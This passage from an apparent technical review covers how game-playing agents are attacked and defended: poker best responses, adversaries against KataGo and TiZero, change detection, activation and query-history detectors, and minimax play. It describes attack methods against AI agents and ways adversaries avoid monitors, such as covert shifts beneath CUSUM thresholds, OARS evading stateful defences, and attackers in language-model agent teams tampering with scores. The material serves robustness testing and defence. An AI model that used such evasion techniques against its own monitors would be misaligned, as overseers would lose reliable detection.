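| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, but it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO, which it barely beat. PULPO won a separate event for taking the most from the other entrants, and it was even more exploitable than Rockhopper. For comparison, a player who folds every hand has an exploitability of 750, and a strong professional aims to win about 50.

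### Calculating the best response exactly

In a small enough game, developers can calculate the agent's worst possible opponent. A program holds the agent's strategy fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. At each possible ending, it takes the opponent's payoff against each hand the agent might hold, weights it by the probability that the agent would have got there with that hand, and adds up the results. At each of the opponent's earlier decisions, it picks the action with the highest total. The total at the start of the game is what this best response earns.

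This requires the agent's action probabilities for every hand in every situation, and a visit to every state of the game. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so visiting them all at three billion a second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues avoided most of this work by processing all of a player's possible hands at once and treating equivalent suits as the same. The calculation then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

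The result is exact, but it assumes an opponent who knows the agent's complete strategy in advance. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without that knowledge would be unlikely to win the full 135 from Hyperborean.IRO.

### Attacking poker programs with a simple rule

In larger games, testers have to make do with the best opponent they can find. Exploitability is a maximum over all opponents, so for any opponent τ,

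u(σ, τ) − v ≤ exploitability(σ)

A successful attack sets a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, subject to sampling error. Testers cannot infer from a failed attack how the agent would fare against opponents they did not find.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs for this game with an attacker called local best response. Each time the agent acts, the attacker uses the agent's own strategy to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands it might hold. The attacker then chooses its action by a rough estimate that assumes nobody bets again. If the pot holds P chips and the attacker has no earlier bet to match, betting a chips is worth

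f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a]

where f is the probability that the agent folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the agent calls. With ten chips in the pot, a bet of ten that makes the agent fold half the time is worth six chips, even if the attacker wins only 40% of the hands in which the agent calls.

The attacker needs the agent's action probabilities for every poker hand the agent could hold in the current situation. A batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when the attacker could only fold or call, and up to eight hours when it could choose from 56 bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. All four lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. The margins in matches between the top three programs of 2016 were less than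 0.024 big blinds per hand.

A fifth program distinguished every hand of cards but had trained with only two bet sizes. When the attacker used only those bets, it lost 536 per hand. An exact best response with the same bets wins 90, so the attacker had failed to find a real weakness. When the attacker could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 per hand. The exact calculation had also left out most of the weakness, because it covered only opponents who used the program's own bet sizes.

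More options do not always make a stronger attacker, however. Against Slumbot, the 2016 runner-up, local best response won 763 per hand when it could use all 56 bets from the start, but 3,763 when it only checked or called in the first two rounds. When it could bet in those rounds, it tended to bet heavily before it had much information about Slumbot's hand.

### Learning a best response with search

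Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the poker-specific estimate with a neural network that learns by playing against the frozen agent. Before each move, the attacker searches ahead, sampling the agent's possible hidden cards and replies from the agent's own policy. The attacker must therefore be able to query that policy in any situation the search reaches. Training took a day on 68 of Google's TPU chips.

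In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where a player's weakness can be calculated exactly, the network-based attacker found between 86% and 97% of it. Timbers and colleagues also compared this attacker with local best response in no-limit hold'em with restricted bets. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% of the weakness and local best response found 65%. Local best response did better against a player who always calls, finding 99% compared with the learned attacker's 69%, because its rough estimate assumes that behaviour. Testers who use only one kind of attacker may therefore miss weaknesses that another would find easily.

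Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In Go, the attacker learned to win no matter how much the agent searched, though this took longer when the agent searched more. The attacker exploited the way unremoved stones are scored, much like the later pass attack on KataGo.

In chess, the attacker beat a version of the agent from early in training but none of the later versions. The later versions were still not close to perfect, since the finished agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe their attacker, which started with random weights, never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from. One way around this problem is to start the attacker against weaker versions, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

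### Attackers that read the agent's activations

Developers can also let a test attacker see inside the agent. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained 20 agents for 50 million steps each to play a simulated football game, then froze them. Some adversaries saw only the field. Others also saw either the agent's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations of its last hidden layer, or all of these.

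Every kind of inside information helped the adversaries. Those that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as those without inside information did after 50 million. The advantage was smaller in attacks on the language model GPT-2, where attackers without the extra information had caught up by the end of training. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system may be unable to test it thoroughly.

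Both sides in the football game see the whole field, so a perfect attacker with a copy of the agent could work out its activations. Reading them directly speeds up learning without changing the most an opponent could win, so the test still gives a lower bound on exploitability. In poker, if the activations revealed the agent's cards, the attacker could win more than any legal opponent, and the test could overstate exploitability.

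### Searching for many different failures

An adversary trained to win may settle on one way of winning and leave other weaknesses undiscovered. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which an agent plays badly. They tested it on TiZero, an agent trained for 45 days on many machines to play 11-a-side football in the same simulator.

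MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, made up of 48 versions saved during its training and three simple built-in programs. It divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball and tries to fill each cell once for every reference policy, which makes 8,160 places in all. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy, and shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
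2. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from there for up to 128 time steps, scoring 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 otherwise.
3. Let TiZero play against itself from the same start, and subtract its score from the reference policy's. The average difference over four repeats is the estimated regret.
4. Store the new situation if its place is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the situation already there.

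From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average, but in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and let a slow-moving opponent walk the ball past three defenders.

The method needs no access to TiZero's internals, but the tester must have suitable reference policies and be able to place the players anywhere. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs. In his thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Samvelyan also uses evolutionary search to find varied prompts that make language models produce unwanted output.

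The true regret in a situation could be higher than MADRID's estimate, because some policy outside the 51 might do better. Individual estimates can also be too high, because the search keeps the highest of many averages, each taken over only four games. Testers should therefore replay the stored situations in new games. They should also check whether an opponent can bring these situations about, because a situation that no opponent can bring about does not make the agent exploitable in a normal match.

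### Was the attacker strong enough?

*Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) offers a simple check for weak attackers. In its Battleship experiments, an adversary learned where to hide its ships from a frozen shooter. Since the adversary could have placed its ships at random, its best response must make the shooter use at least as many shots as random placement does. If the shooter needs fewer, the adversary has not trained enough.

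With 50,000 training steps, the learned placements were easier to hit than random ones in four of nine tests. In the one run that Ahuja repeated with 200,000 steps, the difference from random placement went from −1.4 shots to +0.1. These differences are small for games of about 90 shots, and each comes from only 50 to 100 games per placement method, so some may be due to chance. An attacker that does better than random placement can still be far from a best response.

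Testers can learn more from an attack if they first try it on agents whose weaknesses they already know. Lisý and Bowling tried local best response on a poker player that always calls, which can lose about 50 big blinds a hand. The attack won 34 big blinds a hand when it bet from the first round and 49 when it waited until the third. This test showed the problem with early betting before the attack was used on a serious opponent.

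### What a test report should contain

A report of an attack, especially a failed attack, should let readers judge how strong the attacker was. It should state whether the attacker saw only the agent's moves or also its action probabilities and activations, whether the attacker could choose starting positions, and how many games it played. Developers should give the test attacker at least as much access as a real opponent might obtain.

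The report should also say how much computation was used to train the agent and to attack it. In chess or Go, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play can have the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest telling such programs apart by how much training an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. KataGo's cyclic weakness took far more training to find than its passing weakness.

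Readers also need to know whether the attacker trained against the final system, including its search and any defences. KataGo's passing rule, for example, stopped the first adversary but not one trained with the rule in place.

Finally, testers should check whether weak players can beat the adversary. If they can, as a novice beat the adversary that defeated KataGo, the adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in the agent rather than winning through general skill. MADRID's reference policies serve a similar purpose. If a weaker policy does better than TiZero from the same position, the position was not simply hopeless.

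### Telling policy failure from representation failure

Once testers have found a weakness, they can keep the representation, retrain only the policy and attack again. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduced CFR-BR, an algorithm that does this retraining for limit hold'em. Only the agent uses an abstraction, as in Waugh and colleagues' safer arrangement, and the opponent keeps responding to the agent's current strategy. The agent's strategy is guaranteed to converge, and any exploitability that remains is a representation failure.

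Computing a full best response after every update would have taken 76 days of processor time. CFR-BR instead samples one early deal of the public cards at each update and computes the best response only for the play that follows. The resulting strategies were much less exploitable than those from ordinary training on the same abstraction, which means that much of the original weakness came from the policy rather than the abstraction.

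Neural networks come with no such guarantee of convergence, but testers can follow the same approach:

1. Choose the layer where the representation ends, and freeze the network up to that point.
2. Train an adversary against the original agent and record how much it wins.
3. Replace the later layers with a new policy, and train it against opponents that keep adapting to it. Training against the adversary from step 2 alone may only teach the agent to beat that adversary.
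4. Freeze the new policy and train a new adversary against it, with at least as much access and computation as in step 2.
5. As a control, repeat steps 3 and 4 with a copy of the agent whose whole network can change.

If the adversary in step 4 rarely wins and has passed the checks for weak attackers, the weakness was in the policy. If it still wins but the control agent resists attack, the representation is the more likely cause. If both agents still lose, the test is inconclusive, because the retraining may have been inadequate.

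For the agent that cannot see the lamp and always plays rock, a perfect version of this test would measure an exploitability of 1/2 at first, 5/12 with a new policy, and 0 once the agent can learn to see the lamp.

The new policy in step 3 should be a reasonably large network, since a single layer may be unable to use information that the representation contains. The result also depends on the layer chosen in step 1, because an early layer may preserve a distinction that a later one loses. Repeating the test at several layers can help locate where the information disappears.

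## How can an agent notice during play that its opponent has adapted?

Tests before deployment cannot cover an opponent trained later, so developers can also run a program that checks for adaptation during play. It can monitor whether the agent's rewards fall, whether the opponent's moves become harder to predict, whether those moves depend on the agent's earlier moves, and whether the agent's network produces activations that ordinary opponents rarely cause.

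None of these signals works everywhere. An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random wins, draws and loses with equal probability whatever its opponent does, so its rewards contain no information about a change. In Go, every competent opponent responds to the agent's moves, so those responses are suspicious only if they differ from the way ordinary opponents respond. If an adversary trained before the match and follows one strategy throughout, as the one that beat KataGo did, there is no change during the match to detect.

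### Adding up evidence of a change

A standard method for detecting changes is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, it keeps a running score W and updates it after each observation x:

W ← max(0, W + ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

Here f₀(x) is the probability of x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The program raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

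Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, then shifts to 20%, 60% and 20%. Each paper adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score, each rock subtracts the same amount, and scissors leaves it unchanged. Before the shift, the score tends to fall and stays near zero. After it, the score rises by an average of 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.44 per move, so it reaches a threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, after about 16 moves.

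The threshold h also controls false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h on the average number of observations before a false alarm, which is 1,000 moves here. The actual average is 8,180 moves, because the score moves in steps of ln 3 and has to climb seven of them to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to ln 1,000,000 makes the bound a thousand times larger but only doubles the detection delay, to about 31 moves. When false alarms must be very rare, no method can detect the change much faster.

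Without resetting negative scores to zero, normal play would build up a negative total that hides later changes. A plain average has a similar problem. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a detector that flags a robot when the average log probability of its actions falls too low. In one example, the detector correctly flagged an aggressive robot at the start, but the robot's later normal actions raised the average above the threshold again.

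CUSUM requires a description of the new behaviour in advance. If the opponent in the example shifts to 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors instead, the score has no upward trend, and the alarm takes about 140 moves on average. The program can keep a separate score for each suspected change, but this causes more false alarms. It can also test for a whole range of possible changes at once, but then it usually has to reprocess old observations after every move.

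### The costs of delay and false alarms

Before the shift, the agent's best response is paper, which earns 0.4 points a round. If the opponent switches to playing scissors 60% of the time, paper loses 0.4 a round, while rock would earn 0.4. Even with a detector designed for this shift, a delay of 16 moves makes the agent lose 6.4 points and miss out on the 6.4 it would have earned by playing rock.

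In other games, a short delay in detection can decide the result. In many of the games KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, for example, an alarm based on its estimated chance of winning would have come too late. Lyu and Xu also point out that change detection cannot find an adaptation that comes after the last observation.

False alarms are costly too, because the agent may abandon a response that still works. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of monitoring rewards. They trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the goal halfway through. One detector used the total reward of each episode, another smoothed these totals over eight episodes, and the third, called PPR, measured how sharply the smoothed totals changed. The results are averages over three runs:

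| What the detector monitored | Episodes until first alarm after the change | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 18,424 in one run, missed in two | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Sharpness of changes (PPR) | 251 | 11 | 11 |

The detector using smoothed rewards raised an alarm soonest after the change, within 104 episodes, but it had already been raising false alarms about every 67 episodes. Its alarm is therefore no evidence that it detected the change. PPR raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is more meaningful, although the delay varied widely between runs. These agents were still learning and had no opponent, so the figures may not carry over to a frozen agent under attack.

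### Opponents that avoid the alarm

An opponent that knows how the detector works can make a smaller change to its play. If it moves a small share δ of its play from rock to scissors, then each round an agent that always plays paper scores 2δ fewer points than before, while the detector gains only about 3.3δ² nats of evidence. Halving the shift halves the opponent's gain per round but cuts the evidence to a quarter.

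Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work out the consequences for CUSUM. Let γ be the required average time between false alarms. Against a change of fixed size, the delay grows with ln γ. But if the adversary knows γ and chooses a shift that yields only about 1/γ nats per observation, the delay grows in proportion to γ. This holds even if the detector knows exactly what the new behaviour will be. Applied to the rock-paper-scissors example, their formulas give approximately:

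| Time between false alarms, γ | Play moved from rock to scissors | Moves until alarm | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 percentage points | 16 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 percentage points | 460 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 percentage points | 31 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 percentage points | 460,000 | 510 |

The covert opponent takes more in total, but so slowly that the agent still earns almost 0.4 points a round. Small shifts are more dangerous in games where one rare move can decide the result.

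A detector that keeps updating its estimate of normal play can miss gradual change. Suppose the opponent reduces its use of rock from 60% to 20% by one percentage point every 50 moves. If the detector compares each block of 50 moves with the previous one, the opponent's change accounts for a difference of only one point, while chance alone typically produces differences of about ten points. Comparing recent play with a fixed early record would reveal the drift, but it would also flag harmless long-term changes.

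*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the signals between an agent and its environment. The attacker first learns how the environment normally responds, then imitates it. The paper compares how long the attacker needs to learn a convincing imitation with how long the agent needs to learn enough to detect it.

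### Testing whether moves depend on the agent's past

An opponent can change its behaviour completely without changing how often it plays each move. Suppose the agent repeats the cycle rock, scissors, paper against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random, and breaks even. The opponent then starts to copy the agent's previous move. It still plays each move a third of the time, but it now wins every round, playing rock against scissors, scissors against paper and paper against rock.

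The detector can find that the opponent is copying the agent's previous move by recording the opponent's moves separately for each previous move of the agent. A random opponent matches the agent's previous move a third of the time, while this opponent always matches it. In a CUSUM test for copying, each match adds ln 3 to the score, so the score passes ln 1000 after seven moves. If the opponent copies only 60% of the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two moves, the test needs about 47 moves.

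This test could miss an opponent that reacts to something other than the last move, such as FreqBot2, which plays what beats the agent's most frequent move so far. A broader detector would train two models to predict the opponent's moves, one with access to the agent's past moves and one without, and check whether the first predicts new moves better. It could still find dependence only on features of the history that it has kept.

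### Switching to a stored response

Once an agent notices a change, the quickest remedy is a response that it has already prepared. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) introduced a general framework for this, originally for agents facing unknown tasks. Applied to opponents, it requires a library of policies and a record of how well each one does against each known type of opponent. The agent keeps a belief b(τ), the probability that it is facing type τ, and updates it after using policy π and observing a signal such as its reward:

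new b(τ) ∝ P(signal | τ, π) · b(τ)

It then chooses a policy that is expected to do well under the new belief. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) describes a successor that adds a model of the opponent's own reasoning.

Plain Bayesian updating assumes that the opponent's type never changes, so the agent can be very slow to notice when it does. Suppose the agent knows two types, a rock player (60/20/20) and a paper player (20/60/20), and observes the opponent's moves directly. After 100 moves from the rock player, the agent will have seen about 40 more rocks than papers, so the odds in favour of the rock player will be about 3⁴⁰, or 10¹⁹, to 1. If the opponent then becomes a paper player, the agent needs roughly another 100 moves to reach even odds.

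Setting a minimum of 1% for each belief reduces the wait to about 11 moves. This minimum works like the zero limit in CUSUM and has the same drawback, since the agent would wrongly favour the paper player by chance about once every 900 moves. *SAGE* (2026), a method for language models that play games, keeps one belief based on the whole history and another based on a recent window, and gives the model a combination of the two. *StratFormer* uses the history of the opponent's behaviour when its network chooses each action, so it has no separate step for identifying the opponent.

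*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) also sets a minimum belief, but its agents learn the types during play instead of starting with a fixed library. In twelve small games, this method lost less after opponents switched than the other online methods tested, including a Bayesian filter designed for switches. However, that filter used fixed types, and the comparison did not include change-point detectors.

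Shukla and colleagues also prove that the model that best predicts an opponent before a switch can lead to worse play afterwards. Two types of opponent may behave identically as long as the agent keeps to its current actions but require different responses later. If they differ only in how they react to scissors, for example, the agent can tell them apart only by occasionally playing scissors.

### When no stored type fits

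An agent's beliefs over a fixed list of opponent types must add up to 1, so it can become confident in one type even if none of them fits. Suppose the agent that knows only the rock and paper players meets one that plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. Rocks and papers are equally common, so the evidence favours neither type in the long run. But after 100 moves, one will typically be ahead by about five just by chance. Without a minimum belief, this lead gives odds of 243 to 1 in favour of a wrong type.

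Adding a catch-all type helps. If this type predicts uniform play, its log-likelihood gains about 0.29 nats a move on each stored type, and after about 24 moves it is favored over each by 1,000 to 1. Learning a new response takes further play, and the agent can play its minimax mix in the meantime.

Other methods replace the list with a continuous range of types. According to the overview in *SOM* (2026), GSCU learns to represent opponents' policies as points in a space and trains a single model to respond to all of them. This should help with opponents that resemble a blend of familiar ones, but it doesn't guarantee a good response to behaviour far from anything in training.

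### Detectors that read activations

An adversary that never changes its strategy may still cause unusual activations in the agent's network, as Gleave and colleagues found with simulated robots. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* repeated Gleave and colleagues' statistical analysis with newly trained adversaries and got the same result in most cases.

Neither project turned this into a detector with a measured false alarm rate. In humanoid sumo, two other normal opponents caused activations as improbable as those caused by random play, so a threshold low enough to accept them would also accept random opponents. Neither project trained an adversary to win while keeping the activations normal, which is the most important test if opponents may know about the detector.

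*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents. Its method averages activations from normal runs and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. This protects a team against a compromised member, but it requires access to that member's network, which nobody would have for an outside opponent. The method also updates the average during use, slowly enough to limit the influence of compromised agents it has missed.

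Tests of such detectors can overstate how ready they are for use. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tested a detector for compromised traffic signals on four attacks fixed in advance, such as always showing the same phase. It also gave the detector the fraction of signals that were compromised, so the detector only had to rank the signals by how suspicious they were. In real use, an operator would not know that fraction and would have to choose a threshold.

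*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) detects attackers in a team of language-model agents by scoring how the agents' messages support or contradict one another. In one test, attackers who knew the system alternated between correct and incorrect answers or tampered with the scores. The detector became noticeably worse at identifying them, but the team's answers became only slightly less accurate, because isolating the agents that the attackers had influenced also limited the damage.

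*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes a detector that learns how often each of the agent's actions normally follows each other action, then checks for departures from that pattern while an attacker distorts what the agent sees. In the video game Freeway, the detector made no errors in 12 of 15 set-ups. According to the paper, an attacker who knew about the detector could try to avoid detection by interfering less often, or only in a few chosen situations.

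### Detectors that read query histories

An attacker who searches for a classifier's mistakes usually sends thousands of slightly different inputs. Query-history detectors look for this pattern. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The detector stores a compact description of each input, and if a new input is too similar to an earlier one, it rejects the input or bans the account. One such detector, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%.

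Those attackers were not trying to avoid detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced an attack called OARS, which first sends queries to learn what the detector flags as similar, then keeps later queries just different enough to avoid being flagged. OARS made six standard attacks much more effective against four detectors, including Blacklight.

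Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) responded with a two-step detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. It first groups similar queries, using hidden random choices that make its similarity measure harder to learn. It then checks whether the classifier's confidence scores within a group are correlated over time. Scores for an attacker's queries tend to drift because each query builds on earlier answers, whereas scores for similar images from a security camera should show no such trend.

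On ImageNet photographs, the new detector caught nearly every attack query and had an average false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. It needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack, while the two attacks that Lee and colleagues timed needed at least 20,000 queries to succeed against an undefended classifier. In a separate test on 100 sequences of harmless camera images, Blacklight flagged 96 and the new detector flagged none.

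Lee and colleagues also tested the similarity step against OARS. On 20 ImageNet photographs, neither of two OARS attacks succeeded against it within 50,000 queries, whereas they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight. On a set of smaller images, both attacks failed against both detectors.

OARS, the adaptive attack used in this test, adapts only to the similarity step. An attacker who knew about the second step could try to remove the correlation over time. This is easy in some attacks, such as the 8,001-query attack on linear sketches, where the attacker could choose every query in advance and send them in random order.

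## Can an agent resist adaptation without relearning?

An agent that detects an adversary adapting to it still needs a better strategy to switch to. In a two-player zero-sum game, it can avoid this problem by playing a strategy that no adversary can exploit by adapting.

### The minimax guarantee

Write σ* for the agent's minimax strategy and v for its minimax value. By definition,

u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every opponent strategy τ

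The inequality holds however the opponent arrived at τ, so the agent can expect at least v even if the opponent knows the agent's exact probabilities. The agent only has to keep each random draw secret until it has moved, whereas the noisy-median defence for sketches has to limit what its answers reveal.

In games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, agents often need randomness to reach v. In matching pennies, an agent that always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who knows this. If the opponent had to reveal its choice first, the agent would win every round. Von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that this gap closes once both players can randomise:

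max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ)

In matching pennies both sides equal 0, so an agent that tosses a fair coin loses nothing by announcing it.

The agent also needs enough randomness for the whole match. Suppose it plays matching pennies by picking one of 1,024 prepared sequences of moves at random, and the opponent knows the list. The choice contains ten bits of randomness, and breaking even in one round uses up one bit. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent therefore loses at least 990 points on average. *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games* (O'Connell and Stearns, 2003) studies players limited to a fixed number of such plans. Its exact formula for the value of the game includes the entropy of the player's mixture, a measure of its unpredictability.

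### What minimax play gives up

Minimax play can forgo most of the available winnings. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) calculated how much the best-suited minimax strategy wins from a player who moves at random. It won 32.6% of what a best response would win in Leduc poker, 77.1% in four-card Goofspiel and 45.9% in six-card Goofspiel.

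*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) compared a near-minimax program with responses tailored to particular opponents in limit Texas hold'em. Against a very weak program called A60, the near-minimax program won 0.093 small bets per hand, while the response tailored to A60 won 2.17. But that tailored response lost to all seven other programs in the comparison, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand, while the near-minimax program lost to none of its opponents.

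### Letting the opponent choose at the search limit

In large games, a program has to work out much of its strategy during play, by searching a few moves ahead. If it stores one value for each position where the search stops, it assumes that the opponent will continue in one fixed way, the mistake behind the Rock-Paper-Scissors+ example. Brown and colleagues proposed multi-valued states in 2018 to avoid this. Each position at the search limit has several values, one for each way the opponent might continue. Their method works as follows:

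1. Compute a rough minimax strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint.
2. Choose a small set of continuations for the opponent. One way is to distort the blueprint, for example by multiplying the probability of folding by ten. Another is to solve the limited search, compute the opponent's best response to the result, add it to the set and repeat.
3. Estimate what each position at the limit is worth under each continuation, if the agent follows the blueprint from there.
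4. During play, solve the game up to the limit, where the opponent chooses a continuation. It must make the same choice in all positions that it cannot tell apart, or it would be using knowledge of the agent's cards.
5. After each opponent action, set up a new search from that point and solve again.

Brown and colleagues prove that this recovers minimax play under ideal conditions, where the agent has played a minimax strategy so far and knows what each position at the limit is worth against every deterministic continuation by the opponent. The opponent can play any strategy from the full game by mixing these continuations, so a strategy that is safe in the limited game is also safe in the full one. When the search starts partway through a game, the agent must also know how much a best-responding opponent could already expect with each hand. Otherwise, the opponent might profit from having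 played differently earlier.

No program can list every continuation in a large game, but a few may be enough because the opponent chooses among them separately in each situation it can distinguish. Ten continuations in 100 situations give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Brown and colleagues tested whether a few are enough in a shortened no-limit hold'em game, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The opponent bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the blueprint. Search did worse than rounding the bet to a familiar size when it used one value per position, but with 16 values it did almost as well as if the blueprint had included the bet.

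They then built a program for full no-limit hold'em, called Modicum. It used ten continuations at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. Computing its strategy took 700 core hours, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot and two million for Baby Tartanian8, two winners of the annual computer poker competition. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals:

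| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Both opponents played from stored tables and could not adapt, so these matches show that Modicum was strong but do not measure its exploitability. The proof does not cover Modicum either. In the early rounds, Modicum assumed that the opponent had so far followed the strategy computed for it, and a real opponent could exploit that assumption.

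### Risking only past gains

An agent can win more than minimax play does and still keep the guarantee if it risks only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm developed this idea in 2015, and Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, extend it. The agent keeps an account k, which starts at 0, and updates it after each round:

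k ← k + u(σ, τ) − v

Here σ is the strategy the agent has just used, and τ is the most damaging opponent strategy that fits the move and cards the agent saw. The agent assumes this worst case so that it does not mistake good luck for an opponent's error. In the next round, the agent may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most k.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the agent starts with no points it can safely risk, since uniform play earns 0 on average against every opponent. An agent that must stay fully safe can therefore never exploit even R226Bot, which plays scissors 60% of the time. Suppose a new rule lets the opponent forfeit a round and give up one point. After one forfeit, k, the number of points the agent can safely risk, is 1, which is enough to play rock. If the opponent then plays R226Bot's mix, each scissors adds 1 to k and each paper subtracts 1. With probability 1/3,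 k eventually reaches 0 and the agent returns to uniform play. Otherwise, it can keep playing rock indefinitely. If the opponent adapts by switching to paper, it can win back at most the current value of k.

This method needs an exact minimax strategy, which nobody has for most large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with v′, the worst-case payoff of whatever fixed strategy the agent already has. They prove that the agent can still expect at least v′ per round on average, however the opponent adapts.

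They tested the idea in Kuhn poker, a game in which each player holds one card and there is at most one bet to call. In their version players could choose from four bet sizes, but some agents used a fixed strategy computed for a game with fewer. The opponent played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for 900. The figures are average payoffs per hand:

| Bet sizes in the agent's smaller game | Guaranteed floor, v′ | Fixed strategy | Risking past gains |
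|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.056 | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| Three | −0.118 | −0.079 | −0.043 |
| Two | −0.179 | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| One | −0.297 | −0.223 | −0.155 |

Risking past gains helped every agent, even though the opponent adapted after a tenth of the match. Another version of the method waited until the end to exploit the opponent, when the opponent had stopped playing randomly, and did worse than the fixed strategy in all four cases. The method does not improve the agent's worst-case performance, which falls steeply as the agent's smaller game leaves out more bet sizes.

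### Setting a limit on the risk

The agent can also accept some risk from the start. The restricted Nash response (Johanson et al., 2007) begins with a possibly inaccurate model of the opponent. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely, without the agent ever learning which is the case. The solution is minimax play when p = 0 and becomes a best response to the model when p = 1. For any p in between, no other strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model.

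Against R226Bot, for any p between 5/9 and 5/6, the restricted response plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It earns 0.27 points a round, two thirds of what always playing rock would earn, and its exploitability is 1/3, a third of that of always playing rock. Playing rock in a third of rounds and choosing uniformly at random in the rest has the same exploitability but earns only 0.13 points a round.

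The value of p also limits the agent's exploitability. The agent could always play its minimax strategy in the modified game, so the solution must do at least as well. If "gain" is what the agent wins from the model beyond v, then

p · gain − (1 − p) · exploitability ≥ 0

exploitability ≤ gain · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5, the agent risks no more than it stands to gain. Milec and colleagues (2021) prove a similar bound for programs that search only a few moves ahead, with extra terms for errors in their stored values. In Leduc poker with p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

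Li and Huang add a direct check during play. Their agent raises p as it gathers evidence about the opponent. Before using a new strategy, the agent calculates an exact best response to that strategy and rejects the strategy if its exploitability exceeds a set limit. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss beyond the limit, even against an opponent who knows the strategy.

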